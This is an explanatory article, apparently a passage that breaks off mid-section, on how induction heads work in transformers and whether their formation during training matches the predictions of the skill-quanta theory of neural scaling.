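# Induction head formation as a test of the skill-quanta theory

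## What is an induction head, and how does it work?

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It continues patterns from earlier in a text. If "Dursley" came after "Mr" once, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" the next time "Mr" appears. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic named and explained these components in 2021. Induction heads form during a short period early in training, which makes them a natural test of the skill-quanta theory that networks acquire separate, all-or-nothing skills.

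### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in the text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers train the model on very large amounts of text to do this task, which is called next-token prediction.

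Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicted the next token. For a single token it equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every token. A loss curve plots the average over many tokens during training, so an improvement on one rare kind of token barely changes the curve.

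In each training step, or update, the model processes a batch of text sequences, and an algorithm then shifts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The batch size is the number of sequences in a step. The context length is the number of tokens in a sequence, which limits how many earlier tokens the model can use. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained one of their models with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, so each step covered 16,384 tokens and the full run of one billion tokens took about 61,000 steps.

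### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A transformer has a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. At first, the vector encodes little more than which token is there. Each layer in turn reads these vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since whatever an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

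Attention heads move information from one position to another. A layer usually contains several, running in parallel. Each head computes three shorter vectors at every position $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted mix of the values to the residual stream:

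$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_O$ is a matrix of learned weights. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula splits into two independent parts. The query-key part determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value part determines what the head takes from them and how that changes the prediction.

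### The two-step circuit

In the text "Mr Dursley drove home. Later Mr", two heads in different layers together make "Dursley" a likely continuation. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. Real tokenizers split "Dursley" into several pieces, and the circuit then repeats its work for each piece.

The previous-token head is in the earlier layer. At each position, it attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. In "Mr Dursley", for example, the residual stream at "Dursley" then contains the information that the previous token was "Mr".

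The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second "Mr" its query encodes the current token, "Mr". Its keys encode the marks that the previous-token head left, so the comparison picks out positions whose preceding token was "Mr":

| Position | Token | Mark: preceding token | Match with the query "Mr" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | none | no |
| 2 | Dursley | Mr | yes |
| 3 | drove | Dursley | no |
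| 4 | home | drove | no |
| 5 | . | home | no |
| 6 | Later | . | no |
| 7 | Mr | Later | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2, one place past the earlier "Mr". Its output-value part then copies the token there, raising the logit of "Dursley". The matching depends on the mark and almost not at all on which token is at position 2, but that token entirely determines what the head copies. When no earlier position matches, the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to a special token at the start of the text and add almost nothing.

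Elhage and colleagues worked out this mechanism from the weights of a small two-layer transformer containing only attention heads. One head in the first layer attended mainly to the previous token, and several heads in the second layer built their keys from that head's output, which they named K-composition. If this account is right, the weights that do the matching should favour pairing a token with itself, and the weights that do the copying should be such that attending to a token raises that token's logit. Both predictions held for all the induction heads in the model.

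In a replication, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how complete this description is. Adam Scherlis of Redwood reported the results in a comment published with the follow-up study by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The group replaced each head's attention weights with an idealised version and compared the resulting loss with the loss after deleting the head. Attending only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches on two preceding tokens instead of one recovered a further 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

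The same pairing occurs in models trained for general use. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines an example in GPT-2, where a previous-token head in layer 4 feeds the keys of an induction head in layer 5. Some models also produce the behaviour through other circuits.

### Why one layer falls short

A head in a one-layer model has only the original token vectors as input. Its key at "Dursley" can encode "Dursley" and perhaps a position number, but no earlier head has added the information that "Mr" came before, so the query at the second "Mr" has nothing to match.

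According to Elhage and colleagues, a one-layer attention-only model can learn only a table of word pairs and a set of "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier token changes the odds of what follows the current one. For example, "keep" earlier in the text can raise the odds of "mind" after "in". Such a model can copy crudely. If "Dursley" has occurred anywhere in the text, the model can raise the odds of "Dursley" after "Mr", provided that the training data made the two a plausible pair. It cannot check whether "Dursley" actually followed "Mr" earlier in the text.

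In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define the task as outputting, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. They prove that a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision can do this on sequences of length $n$ only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can do it with $h$ and $m$ held constant and $p$ growing with the logarithm of $n$.

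The proof turns the task into a game between two players. Alice holds a list of $k$ bits, and Bob holds the number of one place in the list. Alice may send one message, after which Bob must name the bit at that place. Alice does not know which place matters, so no message shorter than $k$ bits will always work. The players turn this into an induction task by writing a symbol before each bit, with Bob putting a question mark before the bit he wants and another at the very end. A model that solves the task will output that bit at the final question mark. In a single layer, the keys and values at Alice's bits do not depend on the symbols beside them. Alice can therefore compress the whole list's contribution to each head into a few numbers, sending roughly $hmp$ bits in all, and Bob can finish the calculation alone. Because the message needs at least $k$ bits, $hmp$ cannot be far below $k$ in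 a one-layer model that solves the task.

This bound describes how $hmp$ must grow with input length, and it may not constrain models of practical size. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and a context length of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, one such layer has an $hmp$ of about 147,000, so the theorem alone does not rule out a cumbersome one-layer solution.

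Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed in all of their models with two or more layers but in none of their one-layer models. They then changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key from the position before, which provides information about the preceding token without a second layer. One-layer models with this "smeared key" went through the abrupt improvement seen in deeper models. Because the change added only one trainable number per head, this is good evidence that the ordinary one-layer models failed to form induction heads because they lacked access to the preceding token.

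### Pairs that the model has never seen

The induction circuit can apply the rule "A, B, ..., A, therefore B" to almost any tokens A and B without storing pairs, because its matching part tests whether two tokens are the same and its copying part reproduces whatever token the head attends to. A stored table of token pairs would need an entry for every combination, about 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the training data for each pair would limit the quality of its entry.

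Elhage and colleagues tested this by drawing tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and repeating the resulting sequence three times. Knowing which words usually go together does not help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

The rule also produces errors when a text departs from an earlier pattern. Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel. Once induction heads had formed, their model became much better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs throughout the passage. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

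### Two measurements

Researchers also use repeated sequences of random tokens to identify induction heads. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that does two things on such a sequence. It attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit (copying). They chose random tokens to exclude heads that only attend to words likely to fit. Heads show both properties to varying degrees, so prefix matching needs a numerical score.

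That number is the prefix-matching score. In the version that Aoyama and colleagues use, a random sequence $x$ of $|x|$ tokens appears twice in a row, and the score of a head is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token's earlier occurrence:

$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{i=|x|+1}^{2|x|} \alpha\left(x_i,\, x_{i-(|x|-1)}\right)$$

With four tokens, the input might be "lamp seven green river lamp seven green river". At position 5, the second "lamp", the formula uses the head's attention to position 2, "seven". At positions 6, 7 and 8, it uses the attention to the first "green", the first "river" and the second "lamp", which followed the first "river". If the head gives these four targets weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, its score is 0.8.

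A perfect head scores 1. With the usual sequence of 50 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014, so a strong induction head stands out. The score measures only prefix matching, which is half of the definition. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in larger models that matched prefixes well but lowered the logit of the token they attended to, so these do not count as induction heads.

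The second measurement concerns the whole model. The in-context learning score is the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th, in nats:

$$\mathrm{ICL\ score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Olsson and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which gives a negative number of the same size. A score of 0.4 nats, roughly what their trained models of two or more layers reached, means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The researchers picked the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and found that other choices did not change their conclusions. Because the score is a difference, it does not change when a model improves equally at both positions.

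"In-context learning" also has a narrower, more familiar meaning, few-shot learning, in which a user puts several worked examples of a task into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and the model completes a new case. The in-context learning score measures every way earlier text helps the model predict later text, including a recurring name or a settled topic, rather than performance on a particular task. The two abilities may depend on different parts of the network. Aoyama and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt that attributes few-shot learning mainly to another set of heads, called function vector heads.

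Induction heads became the standard example of a suddenly learned skill because they form in a brief phase change that leaves a visible bump in the loss curve, and researchers can explain what the network learned in terms of two identifiable heads. Olsson and colleagues knew of no earlier phase change in machine learning that had a mechanistic explanation. *What needs to go right for an induction head* (2024) later traced a sudden drop in loss to the same kind of circuit in a small model trained on an artificial task.

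## What does the skill-quanta theory say, and what does it predict for induction heads?

The skill-quanta theory tries to explain why neural networks improve smoothly on average even though some of their abilities appear suddenly. When language models are larger or train on more data, their average loss falls along a predictable curve called a scaling law. Yet a single ability, such as continuing a repeated pattern, can be absent early in training and then appear quickly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network learns a very large number of separate skills, each in a sudden step, and that the smooth curve is the sum of all the steps.

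Scaling laws are power laws, which means that multiplying the size of a model by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same proportion. Michaud and colleagues measured this for Pythia, a series of public language models from the research group EleutherAI, and found that the loss was roughly proportional to $N^{-0.083}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (weights). A model with ten times as many parameters therefore had a loss about 17% lower. A theory of scaling has to explain both why the loss follows a power law and why the exponent has the value it does.

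### Three hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues' most basic hypothesis, discreteness, is that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta by analogy with Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a convention of the language, such as putting a comma after "however". They suppose that a network has either learned a given quantum or not, and that its performance depends only on which quanta it has learned.

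"All-or-nothing" describes a circuit's effect on the loss, since training changes the weights in small steps. Michaud explained the term in a 2023 interview with Michaël Trazzi, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, using the induction circuit as the example. The distance between the current weights and weights that implement the circuit would shrink gradually. But for most of training, the circuit either contributes almost nothing to lowering the loss or works, and the time in between is short. The theory therefore allows a transition of some length, but does not specify how short it must be.

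The hypothesis about order is that some quanta lower the loss more than others, and that a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Small networks would then learn only the most useful quanta, and larger networks would learn less useful ones as well. In the interview, Michaud gave the example that a network with room for only a few quanta should learn basic grammar before it learns where the physicist Max Tegmark works. If every network learns the quanta in the same order, a network's loss depends only on $n$, the number of quanta it has learned.

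The remaining hypothesis concerns how useful the quanta are. Each has a use frequency $p_k$, the fraction of tokens on which the $k$-th most used quantum helps prediction. Michaud and colleagues assume that these frequencies follow a power law:

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \zeta(\alpha+1) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The number $\alpha$ is positive and sets how quickly the frequencies fall. Dividing by $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes them add up to 1.

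### From separate skills to a smooth curve

To derive the loss, Michaud and colleagues assume that each token depends on a single quantum. They call such tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on one gene, and they call tokens that depend on several quanta polygenic. They also assume that learning a quantum lowers the average loss on its tokens from $b$ to $a$, with the same two values for every quantum. After a network has learned the first $n$ quanta, its average loss is

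$$L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} b\,p_k$$

Every token costs at least $a$, and tokens whose quantum the network lacks cost a further $b-a$. Since the frequencies add up to 1, the sum becomes

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k$$

A network that had learned everything would have a loss of $a$, so $L_\infty = a$. The excess over that value depends only on the combined frequency of the quanta still missing. For large $n$, an integral approximates this sum well:

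$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \approx \frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The excess loss is therefore itself a power law:

$$L_n - L_\infty \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha} \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, for example, the three most used quanta help on 61%, 15% and 7% of tokens. Once a model has learned the first 10 quanta, the missing ones account for 5.8% of tokens, and after the first 100 they account for 0.6%, so learning ten times as many quanta leaves about a tenth of the excess loss. The 101st quantum affects only 0.006% of tokens, so even if the model learns it abruptly, the change in average loss would be too small to notice.

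This is the additive quanta model, in which the total loss is a sum of separate contributions from independent quanta. The assumption of equal gains matters little, since Michaud and colleagues still got close to a power law when they worked through a case in which rarer quanta bring larger gains on each token that uses them. The assumption of independence matters more, because the simple sum no longer holds if one token needs several quanta together or if one skill is much easier to learn after another.

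The model connects to real scaling laws once something limits $n$. When the limit is model size $N$, Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so $n$ is proportional to $N$. The loss then falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, and the exponent measured on Pythia is $\alpha \approx 0.083$.

### Two accounts of learning time

The theory has two accounts of how long a network takes to learn a quantum. They give the same scaling exponent but different predictions for individual skills.

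In the example-count account, a network learns a quantum once it has seen a fixed number $\tau$ of examples that use it. Among $D$ training tokens, about $D p_k$ use quantum $k$, so the number of tokens needed is

$$D_k = \frac{\tau}{p_k}$$

Learning a skill that helps on one token in a thousand would take ten times as much text as learning one that helps on one in a hundred. Marcus Hutter published a similar model in 2021 in which a single example was enough. Michaud and colleagues set $\tau$, the number of examples needed, much higher, which makes the resulting curve less dependent on luck.

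The gradient account concerns the speed of training instead. The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss, and the training algorithm uses it to decide how to shift the weights. If only 1% of tokens benefit from a skill, the other 99% contribute nothing to its gradient, and averaging over the batch makes that gradient small. If progress per step is proportional to $p_k$, the number of steps needed is

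$$S_k \propto \frac{1}{p_k}$$

If the most used quantum takes $T$ steps, quantum $k$ takes $T k^{\alpha+1}$.

In both accounts, $n$ grows as the amount of training to the power $1/(\alpha+1)$. Because the loss scales as $n^{-\alpha}$, it falls with exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, whether training is measured in tokens or steps. The loss curve from one training run therefore cannot distinguish between the accounts, but a change in batch size can. Suppose a model with batches of 16,384 tokens learns a skill after 600 steps, or about 10 million tokens, and the skill helps on 1% of them. The model has then seen about 100,000 relevant examples. If the batch size doubles, the example-count account predicts that the model will reach 100,000 examples after 300 steps. In the gradient account, a larger batch only gives a more accurate estimate of the same average gradient, so the model would still need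 600 steps and would use 20 million tokens.

The accounts also differ on repeated text. A second pass over the same training set provides no new examples, so on a strict reading of the example-count account it cannot help the model learn a quantum that has fewer than $\tau$ examples. It does provide more steps, so it could help under the gradient account. Michaud and colleagues used the example-count account for training that reuses a limited dataset and the gradient account for training that goes through the data once. For the gradient account, they wrote only that learning times "may" follow a power law if the gradients do.

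For Pythia, an $\alpha$ of 0.083 implies an exponent of 0.077 for training steps. The measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06, so the models improved more slowly with further training than the theory predicts from their improvement with size.

### The sparse parity experiment

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on multitask sparse parity, an artificial problem in which they knew every skill and its frequency. The problem has 500 subtasks. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on to indicate the subtask, followed by 100 random task bits. Each subtask has its own set of 3 relevant task bits, chosen at random in advance, and the correct answer is whether an odd or even number of them are 1. If subtask 2 uses bits 2, 7 and 31, the network must learn to use those three bits and ignore the other 97.

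Parity suits the theory well because a network that has found only part of the solution gains nothing from it. Knowing two of the three relevant bits gives no information about the answer, since the third is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged.

The researchers set $\alpha = 0.4$, so the frequency of subtask $i$ was proportional to $i^{-1.4}$. The most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples, and the rarest made up about one in 17,000. They trained small networks with one hidden layer for 200,000 steps each, using batches of 20,000 examples, so the rarest subtask appeared about once per batch.

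On each subtask, the loss stayed flat, then fell sharply. These drops came roughly in order of subtask frequency, and the average loss over all subtasks declined smoothly. Each subtask also had a rough minimum network size, below which networks failed to learn it. When the researchers instead trained on a limited dataset many times over, the number of subtasks learned grew approximately as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, in line with the example-count account. The result matched only when the count included subtasks that the network learned after its average loss on new examples had begun to rise.

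The gradient account did less well. Michaud and colleagues recorded when the loss on each subtask first fell below 0.1 bits and compared this learning time with the subtask's frequency:

$$S_k \propto p_k^{-0.81} \quad \text{where the theory predicts} \quad S_k \propto p_k^{-1}$$

A subtask ten times rarer thus took about 6.5 times as long to learn, instead of 10 times. The rarest subtask was about 6,000 times rarer than the most common one, but the fitted relation puts its learning time at only about 1,150 times as long. One possible reason is the training algorithm, Adam, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. A skill with a small gradient then need not be proportionally slow to learn.

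The average loss also fell faster over training steps than the theory predicts, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to the rare subtasks' shorter learning times, but that explains only part of the gap, because using the measured 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The limited number of subtasks may account for some of the rest, since the derivation assumes infinitely many quanta and this network could run out of subtasks to learn.

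The experiment shows that many sudden steps can add up to a smooth power law, including when an ordinary training algorithm has to find the skills by itself. Michaud and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They built separate skills and a power law into the data, so the result cannot show that language has either.

### The evidence from language models

Michaud and colleagues looked for the same structure in language by comparing the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million individual tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped to almost zero between one model size and the next, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. If the theory is right, the tokens with sudden drops are monogenic and the rest are polygenic, meaning that several quanta each lower the loss a little.

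This interpretation makes the theory hard to refute, because a gradual curve could always be a mixture of unseen steps. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a model of gradual learning might be simpler, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that all learning is discrete. Some of the sudden drops could also be due to chance differences between runs, because the comparison used only one training run per model size.

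The researchers also tried to find the quanta automatically. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently, computed the gradient of the loss on each, and grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate the same mechanism inside the network. Many of the groups made sense. One contained continuations of number sequences, and another contained line breaks in text with lines of limited length. The researchers excluded tokens that a model could predict by induction, so this search provides little evidence about induction heads.

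If each group corresponds to a quantum, group sizes should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured value was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On sparse parity, the method returned about −1.1 when the true exponent was −1.4. Michaud also said in the interview that the procedure imposes the discreteness it is supposed to detect, because it puts every token into exactly one group (the passage is also in the published highlights, *Eric Michaud on the Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*).

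More recent support comes from fits to the total loss. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, with repeated passes over the same data. The widely used Chinchilla scaling law adds one term for model size and another for data, so it predicts that extra data helps small and large models equally, but in the experiments it helped large models more. One would expect this from the skill-quanta theory, because a small model has no room for the additional quanta that more data would let it learn. A scaling law based on the theory had a typical error of 0.013 in the loss, compared with 0.027 for Chinchilla, even though it had one fewer adjustable number. Adding a number to control how sharply the loss shifts between being limited by model size and being limited by data reduced the error to 0.008.

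These results make the theory useful for predicting totals, but they do not show that the total consists of sudden steps. Other theories derive power laws without discrete skills, for instance from the number of dimensions along which the data vary. To test the theory more directly, researchers need a skill that they can identify inside a network and follow through training.

### Induction heads as the model for the theory

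Induction heads meet that requirement, but they also helped inspire the theory. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (August 2022), Nanda and Lieberum studied why small networks sometimes memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. They linked this to phase changes, in which performance on a task stays poor for a while, improves rapidly and then levels off. Their motivating example was the formation of induction heads.

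Nanda and Lieberum then conjectured that phase changes are everywhere. If a network consists of many circuits and each forms in its own phase change, the many small drops in loss happen at different times and add up to a curve that looks smooth. They also suggested that scaling laws might follow from the statistics of these circuits, so their proposal contains most of the skill-quanta theory apart from its equations.

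They also use the induction circuit to explain the suddenness. On a sequence of random tokens with a repeated stretch, neither of the circuit's two heads is useful without the other. Early in training both are crude, so improving either one barely lowers the loss and the gradients are weak. As one improves, the other becomes more useful, and the gradients for both grow. Progress therefore speeds up until the circuit is nearly complete.

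Nanda and Lieberum labelled the conjecture speculation and supported it with experiments on small transformers trained on artificial tasks. Phase changes occurred when the models learned five-digit addition and when they learned to complete repeated random sequences. In a task that required ten separate skip-trigrams, the network learned each one in its own phase change. As in the parity experiment, the skills in these tasks were clearly separated from the start.

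Michaud and colleagues cite a study by Nanda and others and the work of Olsson and colleagues on induction heads as strong influences, and their introduction mentions the finding that induction heads emerge in a discrete transition during training. Because they knew about this sudden transition when they devised the theory, the theory's compatibility with it is little evidence in the theory's favor. Closer measurements could still count against the theory, for example by showing that the transition is more gradual than it first appeared. The theory's claims about frequency, additive gains and the timing of learning are more informative, because they come from the mathematical model rather than from earlier observations of induction heads.

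In his January 2026 essay *On Neural Scaling and the Quanta Hypothesis*, Michaud suggests that induction may be the first quantum, which would make it the most frequently used skill. With $\alpha = 0.083$, the formula for $p_k$ assigns about 8% of tokens to the first quantum.

### Six predictions

The theory yields six predictions about induction heads. Those about suddenness and unity follow from the definition of a quantum. The two about frequency depend on the accounts of learning time, and the one about additive gains depends on the assumption that quanta work independently. Permanence follows because, in the model, further training only adds quanta to the list. In the interview, Michaud likewise said that the ability to do induction, once it appears, lasts for the rest of training.

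| Prediction | What it means for induction heads |
|---|---|
| Sudden acquisition | The ability goes from almost absent to almost complete within a small part of training. |
| One unit | The network gains the whole skill at once, with no lasting and useful partial version. |
| Timing set by use frequency | The formation point depends on how often induction helps, either as $\tau/p_k$ tokens or as a number of steps proportional to $1/p_k$. |
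| Sooner learning with more frequent data | If induction helps on twice as many training tokens, the heads form in about half the time. |
| Additive gains | The loss falls on tokens that need induction and stays the same on all others. |
| Permanence | Once the heads have formed, they keep working for the rest of training. |

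## How abruptly do induction heads form?

Induction heads form early in training, while the amount of text the model has seen roughly doubles. During that period, the model becomes much better at using earlier text, and its loss falls unusually fast. The change is quick compared with a full training run, but parts of the circuit begin to connect before the model's predictions improve.

### The phase change in 34 models

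Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. The small models had one to six layers. Some had only attention heads, while others also had the MLP layers of an ordinary transformer, which process each position separately. Six larger models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. They saved checkpoints (snapshots) of each model during training and ran the same tests on every one.

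In models with at least two layers, four things changed together, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens:

- The prefix-matching scores of some heads jumped.
- The in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training.
- The loss curve showed a bump, a stretch in which the loss fell more steeply than just before or just after.
- The path of the losses on individual tokens changed direction.

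To trace that path, the researchers recorded each snapshot's loss on each of the same 10,000 tokens, all from different texts. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these lists of 10,000 losses vary most, so that a training run could be plotted as a line in two dimensions. The line turned sharply during the phase change, which means the model had started to improve on a different mix of tokens.

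The one-layer models, which formed no induction heads, showed none of these changes. The loss of the deeper small models first separated from that of the one-layer models at the phase change.

A two-layer model ended with about the same in-context learning score as the 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, so that advantage largely cancels out of the score.

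Olsson and colleagues used the slope of the in-context learning score to choose the window, so we would expect this score to rise fastest there. Its agreement with the other three measurements is more informative. All models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, so an unusual batch could have affected them all at once. But the small models went through the same change when trained on a different dataset, made up only of internet books.

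The training schedule may also have affected how steep the phase change looks. In the small models, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, increased over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and this warm-up overlapped with the start of their phase change. The warm-up is unlikely to have caused the change, because the one-layer models had the same warm-up and no bump.

### How long the change takes

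Textbook accounts still call this transition abrupt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes the ability as arriving in a narrow window between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. For the largest models, that window was 1–2% of the training run. But the window ends at twice the token count at which it starts, so the change may take as long as all the training before it. For the small models, which trained on about 10 billion tokens, the same window would cover a quarter of the run.

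The paper's technical details give the small models a somewhat different range, 1 to 3 billion tokens. This range may partly reflect differences between models, in which case the change in any one of them was shorter. (The web version by Olsson and colleagues prints "13 billion", more than these models ever saw. The dash in "1–3" has apparently dropped out, since the PDF has it.)

The case for an abrupt change rests mainly on the small models, because the researchers saved them more often. They saved each small model 200 times, once every 50 steps or about 50 million tokens, which gives about 40 snapshots between 1 and 3 billion tokens. The large models had only 14 or 15 snapshots, each after twice as many steps as the one before. One came at 2.15 billion tokens, and for the models that kept the same number of tokens per step, the next came at about 4.3 billion, so only one snapshot fell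 between 1 and 3 billion. With snapshots this far apart, a change that took 200 million tokens could look identical to one that took 2 billion. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot judge the shape of the large models' curves as confidently.

Even a change that takes a full doubling of training steps is fast for language model training. With the exponents that Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia, such a doubling lowers the average loss by only about 2.5–4%. Over a similar doubling, the in-context learning score in Olsson and colleagues' models nearly tripled.

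Later studies have more often estimated when induction heads form than tested how abruptly they form. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, dated their formation to the first checkpoint at which the prefix-matching score passed a fixed threshold. Aoyama and colleagues fitted three straight lines to the score, for a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau, and dated formation to the point where the first two lines meet. Both methods assume there is a jump and then locate it.

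The fitted lines show a flatter rise for models trained on shorter contexts, and no rise for those trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. How suddenly a model acquires induction heads therefore depends on its training conditions as well as on the skill itself.

### Could the measurements create the jump?

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models only because researchers use harsh metrics. If a test requires an exact answer of ten tokens, a model that gets each token right half the time passes 0.1% of the questions. At 80% per token it passes 11%, and at 95% it passes 60%, so steady improvement on each token looks like a sudden ability. Schaeffer and others found smooth curves when they used a graded metric, such as the probability of each correct token or the cross-entropy loss.

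*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes this objection, arguing that jumps remain on some tasks, including modular arithmetic, when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a smooth metric can miss the ability in question. On a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can assign more probability to the correct option without getting better at telling it apart from the wrong ones. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the 2024 study also found tipping points with continuous metrics.

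Most of this debate concerns benchmark scores across models of different sizes, whereas induction heads form during the training of a single model. The choice of metric could also make a gradual change look abrupt during training, but the evidence for induction heads largely avoids this problem. The bump appears in the cross-entropy loss, which is one of the smooth metrics that Schaeffer and others recommend. The in-context learning score doesn't depend on a pass-or-fail rule either, because it is the difference between two such losses.

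The prefix-matching score needs more care, because a softmax produces the attention weights and can turn steady growth into an S-shaped curve. Suppose a head chooses among 75 positions, one of which is the correct match, and gives the match a raw score of $s$ and every other position a score of 0. Its attention to the match is then

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + 74}$$

If $s$ grows steadily through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the attention goes through 0.01, 0.09, 0.42, 0.85 and 0.98. This conversion from $s$ to attention may cause part of the jump in prefix matching. The conversion is part of the network, not a flaw in the test. It determines how much information the head copies, so gradual changes in the weights can cause a real and fairly quick change in the predictions.

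Aoyama and colleagues compared four metrics in a model with 125 million parameters, trained with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 128. For individual heads, they measured the prefix-matching score and how much a head's output raises the logit of the correct token. For the whole model, they used repeated random sequences to measure the average rank of the correct token among all 50,257 candidates, and accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct token ranks first. All four metrics changed abruptly at around the same time, with accuracy slightly behind.

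The researchers also fitted formulas that predict the formation point from batch size and context length, with a separate formula for each metric. Applying these to the settings of this model shows how far apart the metrics can be:

| Metric | Kind of measurement | Predicted start of the rise, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the correct token | graded | about 9,000 |
| Prefix-matching score | graded | about 10,000 |
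| Effect on the correct token's logit | graded | about 12,000 |
| Accuracy | right or wrong | about 48,000 |

Accuracy lags because it can stay the same while the correct token rises from last place to second. The lag depends on the settings. For Pythia's much larger batches and longer contexts, the formulas give a start of about 410 updates when measured by prefix matching and 450 when measured by accuracy. In one set of runs, with a batch size of 512, the model falsely appeared never to learn the task when measured by accuracy, although the correct token's average rank improved abruptly.

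A harsh metric can make induction heads appear to form later than they do, or hide their formation entirely. But it does not explain the jump, because the three graded metrics also show one.

### Progress before the jump

Another objection is that the learning is slow even though the model's predictions improve quickly. Barak and others argued this in 2022 for parity problems like those in Michaud and colleagues' experiment. They found gradual progress inside the network while the loss was still flat. If induction heads form the same way, the phase change is only the last, visible part of a longer process.

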